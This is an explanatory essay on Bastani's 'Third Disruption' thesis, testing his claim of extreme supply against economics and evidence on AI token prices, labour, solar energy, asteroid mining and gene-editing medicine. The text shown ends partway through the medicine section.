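# Aaron Bastani's "Third Disruption": the argument for extreme supply in Fully Automated Luxury Communism

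## What is the Third Disruption?

*Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, published by Verso in June 2019, is a political manifesto by the British journalist Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media. It is about how cheap digital information changes the economy, an effect Bastani ranks with those of farming and steam power. He calls the rise of agriculture the First Disruption, the Industrial Revolution the Second, and the current change the Third. He argues that capitalism cannot survive the Third Disruption because it depends on scarcity, which the new technologies are removing. He wants to replace it with fully automated luxury communism (FALC), a society in which machines do the necessary work and anyone who wishes can live like one of today's billionaires.

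Hudson (2019), a doctoral student of history who reviewed the manifesto for Radical Art Review, read it as two books in one, a history of the present and a list of measures for an elected Labour government. The Third Disruption is part of the history. *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a review in Radical Philosophy, opens with Bastani's statement that he is writing not about the future but "about a present that goes unacknowledged".

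### Marginal cost, extreme supply and post-scarcity

The marginal cost of a good is the cost of making one more unit. A studio may spend a hundred million dollars on a film, but each further copy of the file costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Bastani uses the term "extreme supply" for what happens when marginal cost falls that far and a good becomes so plentiful and cheap that scarcity no longer governs how people use it. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, an interview with Bastani in the student newspaper Exeposé, the interviewer said that large parts of production would cost no more to run than copying and pasting.

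Post-scarcity describes a whole society in which people can meet their material needs, and many of their wants, with very little human work. A country can therefore have extreme supply in recorded music and still be far from post-scarcity if housing and food remain expensive. Bastani argues that extreme supply will spread from information to nearly everything else that people need.

### Farming, steam and information

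Bastani dates the First Disruption to about 12,000 years ago, when people began to keep animals and grow crops. Featherstone's *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’* cites pages 31 to 34 of the book for the scheme and describes this stage as a move from the endless pursuit of survival to a settled life. Food became more plentiful because farmers could raise a surplus. In Bastani's account, this surplus led to permanent homes, more complex cooperation, mastery over other animals, and the habit of planning for the future.

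The Second Disruption began in the mid-eighteenth century with modern science, steam engines and coal. Fossil fuel gave people far more mechanical power than muscle, wind and water had supplied. Manufacturers mechanised production, and capitalism grew into a global system organised around wages and profit.

Information is plentiful in the Third Disruption. The cost of collecting, processing, storing and distributing it in digital form has fallen exponentially, meaning by a similar proportion in each period. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, quotes the manifesto's central claim, that "information, resources, energy, health, labour and food want to be free". Bastani expects information technology to make everything on that list cheaper, and he takes much of the reasoning behind the claim from the economist Paul Romer and the management writer Peter Drucker.

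Bastani predicts that the resulting social change will make waged work "as much a relic of history as the feudal peasant and medieval knight". Although he claims to be describing the present, this part of his argument is a forecast. Historians can describe the societies that followed the adoption of farming and steam power. Information technology has already made at least information itself cheaper, but the new society Bastani expects has not emerged.

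### The five crises

A long review on the site of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, breaks the manifesto into four steps. Society faces several grave crises; the technologies of the Third Disruption could solve them; an economy run for profit gets in the way; and a change of ideas and political programme could clear the obstruction. The crises come first because they explain the urgency. Bastani calls them collectively the Great Disorder, and he counts five:

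- climate change and the other consequences of global warming;
- growing scarcity of resources, particularly energy, minerals and fresh water;
- the ageing of societies, as longer lives and fewer births undermine pensions and the wider social contract;
- a growing surplus of global poor, an "unnecessariat" whose labour has no value to employers;
- technological unemployment, as machines take over both physical and mental work.

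On Featherstone's reading, these pressures will consume capitalism over about twenty years. Bastani proposes a remedy for most of them: solar power, wind and batteries for climate change; asteroid mining for mineral shortages; genetic medicine for ageing and disease; and synthetic food for hunger. Automation is both a problem and a remedy, because machines that replace workers take away their income as long as people live by wages, but would otherwise only relieve them of drudgery.

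*Fully automated luxury barbarism* attributes the problems that Bastani identifies primarily to capitalism's relationship to technology. This fits technological unemployment but fits ageing much less well, because longer lives and fewer births would strain pensions under any economic system in which the young support the old. So the five crises do not all count against capitalism in the same way, and some are reasons to want the technologies quickly regardless of who owns them.

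### Communism as the end of scarcity

By "communism" Bastani means "a society in which work is eliminated, scarcity replaced by abundance", and in which labour and leisure blend into each other. He attributes this usage to Marx. *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist* (Bastani, 2020), an excerpt from the book that Verso put online, sets out Marx's distinction between a realm of necessity, where people wrestle with nature to stay alive, and a realm of freedom beyond it. Socialism is still in the realm of necessity because people have to work and goods are scarce, although democratic control makes the sharing fairer. Communism begins when work is no longer a means of survival and becomes something closer to play.

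The "luxury" in the title follows from the same idea. Bastani writes, "Communism is luxurious – or it isn't communism." Under scarcity, a luxury is whatever goes beyond need. He reasons that if information, labour, energy and resources all become permanently cheaper, people will satisfy their needs and then stop distinguishing between the useful and the beautiful.

This is also why Bastani thinks communism was impossible before now. The technologies for a society without scarcity or work did not exist in the Russian Empire of 1917, he writes, or anywhere else until the late 1960s. He compares attempting communism before the Third Disruption to attempting to build a flying machine before the Second, when Leonardo da Vinci could conceive of one but not build it. On this account, the twentieth-century states that called themselves communist were not communist and had no means of becoming so.

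That conclusion follows largely from Bastani's definition of communism. If communism means abundance without work, nobody could have had it before there were machines to do the work. A reader who defines communism as common ownership of land and factories, the more usual sense, will judge the twentieth century differently. Bastani told Exeposé that whether FALC is real communism was "a more valid question" than some others put to him, and he drew on Marx's *Grundrisse* and *Capital* to defend his reading. But his definition describes how people would live and leaves out who would own the machines. Abundance could in principle arrive with ownership unchanged, so he needs a separate argument for why it would not, or should not.

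### Mason, Srnicek and Williams

Two books published in 2015 had already made much of Bastani's case, one of them *PostCapitalism* by Paul Mason, then economics editor of Channel 4 News. According to Parker, in *Postcapitalism*, Mason starts from the observation that economics deals in scarce goods while information is abundant. Bastani's economics starts from the same observation. Mason writes that the standard model of prices "breaks down" when it includes products with zero marginal cost. He told Prospect in *Paul Mason's guide to a post-capitalist future* (2015) that the price of information would naturally fall towards zero, and that firms such as Apple and Google avoid this only by holding monopolies.

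Mason's history differs from Bastani's. Mason uses the long waves of the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff, cycles of roughly fifty years in which new technology drives an upswing and a downswing follows. He adds class struggle to this account. In earlier downswings, workers resisted wage cuts, so employers had to innovate to recover. After 1980 governments and employers broke the unions, and the old wave continued on low pay instead. Mason thinks educated and connected "networked individuals" will bring in the new economy. Parker thinks he doesn't describe them well enough, because he says in one place that they have little interest in politics and in another that they camp in city squares for radical change.

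The other book was *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which called on the left to demand full automation, a shorter working week, an income for every citizen and a weaker work ethic. Srnicek and Williams also wanted to make labour more expensive so that firms would have a reason to invest in machines. They set out to bring about automation, whereas Bastani expects it to come anyway and asks who will benefit.

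Bastani's main addition is a wider range of goods. Mason had already applied the zero-cost rule to software inside physical machines, but Bastani extends it to energy, minerals, food and medicine, and so to most of what a household buys. His history also covers 12,000 years, against Mason's two and a half centuries. Dale credits him, unlike Srnicek and Williams, with taking the environmental crisis seriously and not being hostile to local economies. Where they propose a basic income, Bastani proposes universal basic services, which the state would provide directly. Bastani himself stresses what the four writers have in common. He told Exeposé that they had broken with two habits of the left since the late 1980s, the anarchist habit of putting social relations before everything else and the deep green habit of putting nature first. In his view, neither group gave technology and production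 their due.

### Dale's objections to the history

Dale, who teaches politics at Brunel University, calls Bastani's account of the past "remarkably Whiggish", meaning that it treats history as steady improvement. Dale objects that Bastani leaves out the harms of the First Disruption, and directs readers to *Against the Grain*, in which the political scientist James C. Scott argues that early farming brought epidemics, heavier toil and states that relied on forced labour. Surplus grain fed tax collectors and armies as well as the people who grew it.

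Dale objects to Bastani's order of events in the Second Disruption. Social relations had changed before the machines arrived, which Bastani mentions only in passing. In England, for example, landowners had enclosed much common land, and many country people already worked for wages, before steam engines were widespread. Dale adds that the great gains in productivity owed as much to imperial land grabs, and to new ways of organising and disciplining workers, as to new technology. He makes the same point about the present, attributing the sharpest fall in the price of solar panels to the move of manufacturing to low-wage China.

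The IMF (2025) writes that AI, like steam, electricity and computing before it, will need new kinds of organisation and new ways of working before the economy gets its full benefit. This supports Dale's point about organisation, but not those about empire or discipline. Figures on living standards also suggest a delay. The blog Strange Loop Canon, reviewing the economic history *Slouching Towards Utopia*, reports that the average person's standard of living rose by barely a third between the birth of Jesus and the start of the eighteenth century, a period in which much of humanity already farmed. After 1750, in the age of steam, it scarcely doubled in 120 years even in the global North, growing by less than 0.6 percent a year. If the Third Disruption took as long, twenty years would be far too short, although the IMF does expect AI to affect productivity faster than the earlier technologies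 did.

Bastani could answer Dale from his own text. Citing the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, he writes that how people create and use technology, and who gains from it, "depends on the political, ethical and social contexts from which it emerges". Read literally, he concedes nearly all of Dale's argument here, including that politics shapes which machines people build as well as how they use them. But Bastani does not tell the story of the first two disruptions that way. In his version, people find a new technique, plenty follows, and society rearranges itself. The statement about politics describes his hopes for the Third Disruption better than it describes his history.

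### How much rests on the parallel

The economics of extreme supply survives most of these objections. Whether solar panels, gene therapies and robots keep getting cheaper depends on current costs in those industries, not on what archaeologists discover about Neolithic villages. A rough account of the first two disruptions is also enough if their purpose is to convey the scale and pace of the third, which is how Hudson reads them. Hudson says many historians would dispute how uniform those changes were, but few would dispute their importance. Bastani used the comparison this way in a New York Times passage quoted by Futurism, where he wrote that the coming society will differ from ours as the twentieth century did from feudalism.

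The parallel matters more to his claim about capitalism. Bastani needs the reader to accept that a large enough change in production brings down the social order around it, but he chose his two examples because they turned out that way. Mason counts four long waves since the 1780s. Capitalism survived the first three by changing its form; at major turning points, he writes, the system "morphs and mutates in response to danger". In his view, the fourth has run on far too long, and the renewal that should have followed it has not come. Bastani's two cases suggest that a new kind of society will come next, while Mason's three completed waves suggest another kind of capitalism, unless something is different this time. Mason thinks it is different, because unions are too weak to force employers to innovate and information drives prices towards zero.

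The parallel has a further gap, because neither farming nor steam ended scarcity. Farming made food more plentiful but also made fertile land worth fighting over. Industry made cloth and iron cheap, but people still paid for coal, ore and a room near the factory. Bastani claims that information technology can end scarcity, so he needs a reason that did not apply to farming or steam. His reason is that a second copy of a file costs almost nothing, which was never true of a sack of grain or a ton of coal.

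## Why would costs fall towards zero?

Bastani gets from cheap files to cheap everything in four steps:

1. Anyone can copy digital information at almost no cost.
2. Instructions, such as designs, software and genetic sequences, make up a growing share of what a product is worth.
3. Information technology also cuts the cost of the energy, labour and materials in the physical part of the product.
4. Everything therefore tends towards extreme supply.

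The claim about copying is almost literally true. For the rest of his argument, Bastani draws on Drucker, Romer, the chip-making trend known as Moore's law, and a slogan from the early days of personal computing.

### Drucker, Romer and Moore's law

According to Dale, Bastani takes from Drucker the idea that information "had become the primary factor of production", ahead of labour, land and capital. Drucker's ranking doesn't imply that the other inputs will become cheap. If a product costs £100 to make and £70 of that is for design, it would still cost £30 if the design became free.

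Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. A century earlier, people could make images with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment; by 1990 they were coating plastic tape with it to record video. The material was the same, but the instructions had improved. Designs differ from other inputs because, once someone has paid to work out the instructions, people can use them over and over at no additional cost.

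Romer therefore calls a design non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of it does not limit another's. He contrasts it with the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person, so training a second person costs as much as training the first. He also distinguishes rivalry from excludability, an owner's power to stop others from using a good. Software is non-rival, but its owner can exclude people through copyright or encryption.

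Romer's main example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If A stands for designs and X for factories, workers and other rival inputs, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), so doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output. If the firm also doubles its engineering time to 20,000 hours, each drive in the example has 50% more storage, so two factories produce three times the original total storage.

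Dale quotes Bastani's version of this, in which information is the most valuable input and is "capable of infinite replication at near zero cost". This is fair to Romer on designs, but Romer's firm still has to pay for the second factory, and in his formal model the cost of making each unit of a new good stays constant. *Info-Goods Change Everything*, a text that appears to come from Mason's *PostCapitalism*, blurs the difference between copying a design and making the product. It lists a music track, a film and the design of a turbofan engine as things that anyone can now copy and paste, although somebody would still have to cast the engine's blades.

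Bastani bases his sense of how fast costs can fall on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes this to imply that the price of a given amount of computing halves in about the same time. After twenty years at that rate, the price would be roughly a thousandth of what it was.

### What Stewart Brand said

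The slogan "information wants to be free" comes from the writer Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who said it at the first Hackers Conference in 1984. People usually repeat only half of the remark, which Brand gives in full in Long Now's *The history of “information wants to be free”*. He said that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", but that it also wants to be free, because "the cost of getting it out is getting lower ...". The two, he said, were fighting against each other. In a book three years later, he added that the tension would not go away and that each round of new devices made it worse.

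Brand was describing a lasting conflict over the price of information. The low cost of copying pushes the price down, while the information's value to the buyer lets the seller keep it up. When Bastani writes that resources, energy, health, labour and food also "want to be free", he extends only the part of Brand's remark about downward pressure on price.

### Marginal cost, average cost and price

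Suppose a firm spends £1,000,000 writing a program and 1p delivering each copy. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of copies and c the marginal cost, the average cost of a copy is F/n + c. With a million copies, that is £1 + £0.01, or £1.01. Now suppose the firm spends the same £1,000,000 designing a device that costs £50 in metal, glass and assembly to make.

| Copies made | Average cost of the program | Average cost of the device |
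|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £1,000.01 | £1,050.00 |
| 1,000,000 | £1.01 | £51.00 |
| 100,000,000 | £0.02 | £50.01 |

The program's marginal cost is 1p in every row, but its average cost is low only when many people use it. Similarly, a drug for a rare disease could cost pennies to manufacture and still have a very high average cost, because so few patients share the cost of the research. A larger market spreads the device's design cost over more units, but its average cost cannot fall below the £50 set by its physical inputs.

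Price need not fall to marginal cost. If the firm sold a million copies of the program at their marginal cost of 1p, it would take in £10,000, which would cover delivery but none of the £1,000,000 fixed cost. Romer makes the same point about disk drives. If they sold at marginal cost, the revenue would cover wages and interest on the factory but not the design. Someone has to pay the fixed cost, whether buyers, taxpayers or volunteers. *Info-Goods Change Everything* gives the example of a song on iTunes, which cost Apple next to nothing to store and send but sold for 99p.

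### The experience curve

To bring the £50 down, the firm has to get better at making the device. This tends to follow the experience curve, also called Wright's law after the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright, who found the pattern in 1936. Our World in Data distinguishes it from Moore's law, which relates progress to time. The experience curve relates cost to the total amount produced so far, so costs fall only if people keep making and buying the product.

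If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total output, then after d doublings it is 0.8^d of its starting value. Ten doublings reduce cost to about 11% of that value, but they require total output to grow about a thousandfold. Another ten would reduce it to about 1%, at more than a million times the original output. Cost never reaches zero, and most products will run out of buyers long before their cost gets close to it.

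A product's cost falls less if one of its physical inputs does not get cheaper. Suppose £20 of a £100 product is a metal whose price and quantity stay fixed, and only the other £80 follows the curve. After ten doublings the £80 falls to £8.59, so the product costs £28.59, or 29% of its starting cost instead of 11%. Further doublings bring the cost closer to £20 but never below it.

### "Bastani's Law"

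Bastani's answer to this takes account of the difference between physical goods and digital files. Miners and smelters also use energy, labour and machines to produce the metal. If all of those get cheaper, so does the metal, and the cost floor drops. His argument therefore depends on the costs of all inputs falling together. In Bastani's account of Marx, competition pushes costs down because firms that must sell cheaply keep looking for costs to cut and tasks to automate. Dale quotes Bastani's conclusion that "everything will become permanently cheaper".

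Dale mockingly calls this "Bastani's Law" and complains that it lets Bastani dismiss limits on resources and scale. In Dale's retelling, each solution creates a need that the next must meet. Laboratory-grown meat may take more energy than farming, so solar power must be abundant. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries will strain the supply of copper, lithium and nickel, so companies must mine asteroids. Dale also quotes Bastani's concession that, without asteroid mining, the limits of the earth would leave post-capitalism in "conditions of abiding scarcity". So even on Bastani's account, abundance requires a new source of materials as well as cheap information.

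Food is the clearest example of how free information doesn't make a product free. Bastani draws from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s, the lesson that "food is ultimately information", and argues that because information tends to become free, food does too. But wheat seed contains its own growing instructions and has copied them for free since farming began. Bread still costs money because wheat needs land, water and fertiliser, and someone has to harvest, mill and bake it. Better seed can reduce how much land, water, fertiliser and labour a loaf requires, but can't replace them.

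Atus Mariqueo-Russell and Rupert Read make a similar objection about energy in *Fully automated luxury barbarism*. They accuse Bastani of imagining a Moore's law for solar and wind power while ignoring physical limits on both. The Shockley–Queisser limit caps the share of sunlight that a simple solar cell can turn into electricity at about a third, and the Betz limit caps the share of the wind's energy that a turbine can capture at 59%. Chip designers had far more room for improvement. But these limits apply to efficiency, not price. Panels can keep getting cheaper to make long after they stop getting more efficient, so the objection rules out only one route to cheap energy.

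Bastani's argument does not require costs to reach zero. Tap water in a rich city costs something, but people there don't think about the price before filling a glass, so it counts as extreme supply by his own definition. The general argument gives good reason to expect many goods to become cheaper, but we can't use it to predict which will ever be as cheap as tap water, because that depends on how low the cost of each good can go.

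### The price of AI output

Output from AI models is a useful test of the argument because it is information that takes chips and electricity to produce. Anyone can copy an existing answer for free, but companies charge for new ones by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word.

The price of using language models has collapsed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds a 60-fold fall, from the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in 2020 to the $1 it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, in July 2026. Du finds a 600-fold fall by ending instead with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents in early 2025. Both comparisons understate the change, because the newer models are also far more capable. To hold capability fixed, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests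 of science, mathematics and programming, and found that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives roughly the same range, with the warning that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

The reasons for the fall support Bastani's argument. Du attributes nearly all of it to better software and model design, and almost none to better chips. Gundlach and colleagues remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and still find that improved algorithms cut the cost about threefold each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, which by Du's figures reduces the computing required 18-fold. Here better instructions reduced a physical input, as Bastani expects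 them to do across the economy.

Running an AI model still has a marginal cost. Du writes that once a company has trained a model, this cost depends on chips, memory bandwidth and energy. Epoch AI adds that a company can spread the cost of training over more users, but has to pay the running cost again for every use. In the worked example, the training cost is F and the running cost is c. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the electricity at 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens. The paper also predicts that total energy use will rise as tokens get cheaper, because people will buy so many more. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the same effect with coal after steam engines became more efficient.

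The best models have not followed the downward trend in prices. Du finds no steady fall in the price of flagship models, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top performer on their tests rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because newer models use far more tokens before answering. Models that match last year's best quickly become cheap, but people who want the best current models may pay more than before, which is a problem for Bastani's promise of luxury for everyone.

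### Memory chips and listening time

Cheap AI output has also made other goods more expensive. The data centres that run AI models need a great deal of memory, which phones also need. IDC, a market research firm, expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, 28.7% more than the year before, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони знову подорожчають* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the firm's December forecast. Long-term contracts and orders for AI infrastructure already take up about half of the world's memory production capacity, and manufacturers prefer those customers because servers are more profitable. The forecast for 2027 is a further price rise of 16.5%, to $682, and a 12.6% fall in shipments after a 14% drop in 2026, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

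Part of the increase in the average comes from cheap phones disappearing. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. This hardly helps Bastani's case, since poorer people buy those phones. The shortage may well pass. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when new factories open, although it doubts that prices will quickly return to their old levels. A few years of high prices do not refute a long-run forecast, but they do show that "permanently cheaper" is too strong, because when one good becomes abundant, demand for its inputs can make other goods scarce for years.

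Some scarcity would remain even if chips and electricity were free. When Brand made his remark in 1984, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, replied that information should be free "but your time should not", as the journalist Steven Levy recalls in *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*. If AI models supplied a music service with 100,000 new three-minute songs a day, free of charge, one day's songs would take about seven months to play without a break. Listeners would not have time to hear most of them.

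## How close are labour, energy, minerals, medicine and food to extreme supply?

None of the five sectors has reached extreme supply. Labour and energy have moved furthest towards it since 2019, because AI can now do some office work cheaply and solar panels cost very little. Minerals, medicine and food are much further behind.

| Sector | Bastani's forecast | Position in 2025–26 | What still costs money |
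|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Machines take over most physical and mental work | An AI agent matches professionals on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects | Tasks that still need people |
| Energy | An end to energy scarcity | Solar power costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in daytime | Storage, backup and grids |
| Minerals | Near-limitless metal from asteroids | No company has mined an asteroid | Getting there and bringing ore back |
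| Medicine | An end to inherited and age-related illness | One gene-editing treatment has a list price of $2.2 million | Separate manufacture for each patient, and hospital care |
| Food | Meat without animals | A few firms sell tiny amounts | Nutrients, steel tanks and sterile conditions |

### Labour and "peak human"

On pages 74 to 78 Bastani introduces the idea of "peak human" by analogy with "peak horse". The number of horses in the United States peaked in the 1910s. After that, an additional horse was not worth its feed and care, as the World Economic Forum (2015) explains. By 1960 the population had fallen by 85%, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. Horses were as strong as ever, but tractors and lorries did the same work for less. Bastani expects demand for human labour to peak in a similar way, as machines become able to do mental as well as physical work.

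Human workers are in danger when a machine can do their job for less than they need to live on. Employers would then have no reason to pay a wage that could support them. The economist Wassily Leontief gave a similar warning in the early 1980s, when US unemployment topped 10%. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since, and that median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared.

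Unlike Leontief's machines, though, today's can do a lot of office work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which still fell short on most projects. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most of the physical jobs that Bastani wants machines to do.

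Employment has changed much less than these scores. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new US graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and reports that personnel managers see the effect of AI mainly in merged roles and in vacancies that firms choose not to open. If AI is reducing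 employment, it seems to be doing so by keeping beginners out rather than by replacing workers in general, as engines replaced horses.

Software should be an easy case for Bastani, because programs are information and AI is good at writing them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They proposed twice as many code changes, and the share later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

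Both figures can be true because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the original time, so a team can produce about 1.3 times as many. Even if coding were instant, the team could produce only 56% more releases unless the other work also got faster.

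The economists Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy, calling the slow tasks "weak links". In their model, automation accelerates growth, but the acceleration raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They calibrate the model on historical evidence, so it could be badly wrong if AI automates the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Some tasks may stay with people even then. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a live concert, where part of what the audience wants is a human performer.

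### Benanav's explanation

Weak demand for labour can also have causes other than machines. The historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, treats Bastani's book as part of an "automation discourse" shared by people from Silicon Valley to the far left. They believe that machines are already displacing workers, that almost full automation is near, that this will be a disaster as long as people need wages, and that a basic income is the solution. Bastani fits this description less closely on the last point, since he prefers free public services.

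Benanav blames slow economic growth. He argues that since the 1970s the world's factories have been able to make more than they can sell, so output has grown slowly and laid-off industrial workers have moved into poorly paid services. Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 3%, employment grows by 2%. If output growth drops to 1%, employment shrinks by 2% a year, even though the machines are improving no faster than before. Jacobin's *Automation Isn't the Cause of Unemployment* (2023) makes the same case and adds that a country can deindustrialise while its number of factory jobs rises, if its total workforce grows faster.

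Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) objects that past trends in output and employment cannot tell us how a new technology will spread, and that Benanav focuses on manufacturing when most workers in rich countries are in services. Both objections are stronger now. In 2019 Benanav could write that digital assistants did not answer questions or translate documents well enough to work without human help, but the freelance scores of 2026 have made that out of date. They do not affect his account of the decades before AI, which never depended on what machines would later be able to do. In a 2025 essay, *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, he predicted that AI would deskill jobs and increase surveillance more than it would eliminate work. The employment figures so far are closer to that prediction than to "peak human". Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*,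 calls the data mixed under the heading "When Do Humans Become Horses?"

### Energy

Bastani calls solar energy "Limitless, Clean, Free" and foresees "the end of energy scarcity altogether". He is right about the panels, which Chinese factories were selling for around ten US cents per watt in 2025. At that price, a panel that can power a small fridge in full sun costs less than a restaurant meal.

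Solar electricity costs more if it must also be available at night. *How cheap is battery storage?* (2025), by the think tank Ember, puts the average price of solar power at $43 per megawatt-hour and the cost of storing it at $65. A solar farm that saves half its output for the evening would have to charge about $43 + 0.5 × $65, or roughly $76 per megawatt-hour (7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour). That is still cheap, but it covers only an ordinary day and night, not a cloudy week or a northern winter. Bastani expects electric cars to help by serving as "giant portable batteries". This could save a good deal of money, since the owners will have bought the batteries anyway, but they may want them fully charged by morning.

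On the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi, one of Bastani's examples, the renewable share of electricity has been much higher at brief peaks than over a full year. The island's utility ran on 90% renewable power for brief periods on four days in January 2016, according to Hawai'i Free Press' *On Peak Solar Days, Kauai Momentarily Hits 90% Renewable Energy* (2016). Over the whole of 2025, the share was 52.8%. Solar supplied 38.8% of the island's electricity that year, with 24.5% from solar farms and 14.3% from rooftop panels, according to the utility's figures in Hawai'i Free Press' *KIUC 2nd Highest in State in Renewable Generation for 2025* (2026).

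Progress there has also been slow. Hawai'i Free Press reported that solar already supplied 38.1% in 2023. The total renewable share was higher then because hydropower and biomass plants produced more. The utility reported a renewable share of 56% for 2019, though it may have calculated it differently. It now expects to approach 90% by 2030 if two new solar and battery plants open as planned.

The proposed contract for one of them sets a price of 13.34 cents per kilowatt-hour with four hours of storage, according to Kauai Now. An older plant, Lāwaʻi, sold its power for 11 cents in 2019, which is about the same after inflation. ICA, the international federation of cooperatives, put Lāwaʻi's price at 30% below the cost of diesel. The utility estimates that the average household bill in May 2026 would have been $41 higher without its large solar farms. Dependable solar power on Kauaʻi has therefore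 been a cheaper substitute for diesel, but its price has not been heading towards zero.

A review of the book in UnHerd points out that oil once seemed to give rich countries an extreme supply of energy, until embargoes, exhausted fields and global warming exposed its drawbacks. The reviewer thinks that renewables, with luck, might restore the abundance people believed they had half a century ago. This underrates renewables, since sunlight does not run out and no cartel controls it, but the history of oil is a fair reason not to judge an energy source by its price in its best years.

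### Minerals and the value of Psyche

Bastani argues that FALC requires asteroid mining because he doubts the earth's crust can supply enough metal for the solar panels, batteries and robots in his other forecasts.

His favourite candidate is 16 Psyche, a metal-rich asteroid about 220 kilometres across that orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In Dale's account of the book, a NASA probe might reach it by 2026, and miners could later harpoon the asteroid and tow it to an orbit near the earth. NASA launched the probe in October 2023. It is due to arrive in 2029 and will photograph and measure Psyche from orbit, without landing. Private firms have made less progress. AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine platinum-group metals, launched a small scout craft in February 2025 and lost contact with it soon afterwards. The NESS's *Mining Asteroids* (2025) concludes, "We are not close to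 mining asteroids".

Bastani writes that the mineral wealth of the asteroids, shared equally, would come to more than $100 billion per person. For eight billion people that is $800 quintillion, or about eight million times what the world economy produces in a year. The figure is based on today's prices, which exist only because metal is scarce. Steelmakers produce just under two billion tonnes a year, and if half of the asteroid Psyche's mass is metal, Psyche alone could supply them for about six million years. Nobody could sell $100 billion worth of iron if everyone else had the same amount, and the price would drop to whatever it cost to mine and deliver the metal.

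So the asteroids can't both make people billionaires at today's prices and bring extreme supply. Bastani half admits this in the book's introduction, in a story about an investor. He is more explicit in a passage quoted by UnHerd, where he asks how investors in space mining would get a return. He suggests they could copy the diamond industry and "artificially restrict the supply", selling just below the cost of the cheapest mine on earth. Under collective ownership, by contrast, he expects prices to "drop close to zero". His valuation depends on today's prices, although he is arguing for extreme supply. He could drop the dollar figure and keep the argument, because cheap metal is useful even if it makes nobody rich.

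Asteroid mining may not be necessary either. Mineral forecasts often fail because manufacturers adapt. Centauri Dreams' *Mining Asteroids for Fun and Maybe Profit* describes a 2003 business case that assumed demand for platinum would double in a decade as cars switched to hydrogen fuel cells. Demand fell because engineers learned to use less platinum in each cell and found cheaper alternatives. This weakens the case for investing in asteroids but helps Bastani's broader argument, since better designs can stretch the metals on earth further than he assumes. The article also says water is the easiest thing to extract from an asteroid, but water would be more useful for spacecraft than for making batteries.

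### Medicine

New medical technologies could, in Bastani's words, "spell the end of age-related and inherited illness altogether". The information-based part of medicine has followed his theory closely. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 by 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

Medical treatment can still be very expensive. Casgevy, the first approved medicine to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, treats sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. British regulators approved it in November 2023 and American regulators a month later, and its maker, Vertex, set a US list price of $2.2 million. Doctors collect stem cells from the patient's blood, technicians edit them in a laboratory, and the patient has chemotherapy to clear space in the bone marrow before the cells go back in. Each patient needs their own cells, so a factory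 cannot make one batch for everybody. Patents and research costs help explain the price, but even without them each patient would still need a hospital stay and a separately made treatment.

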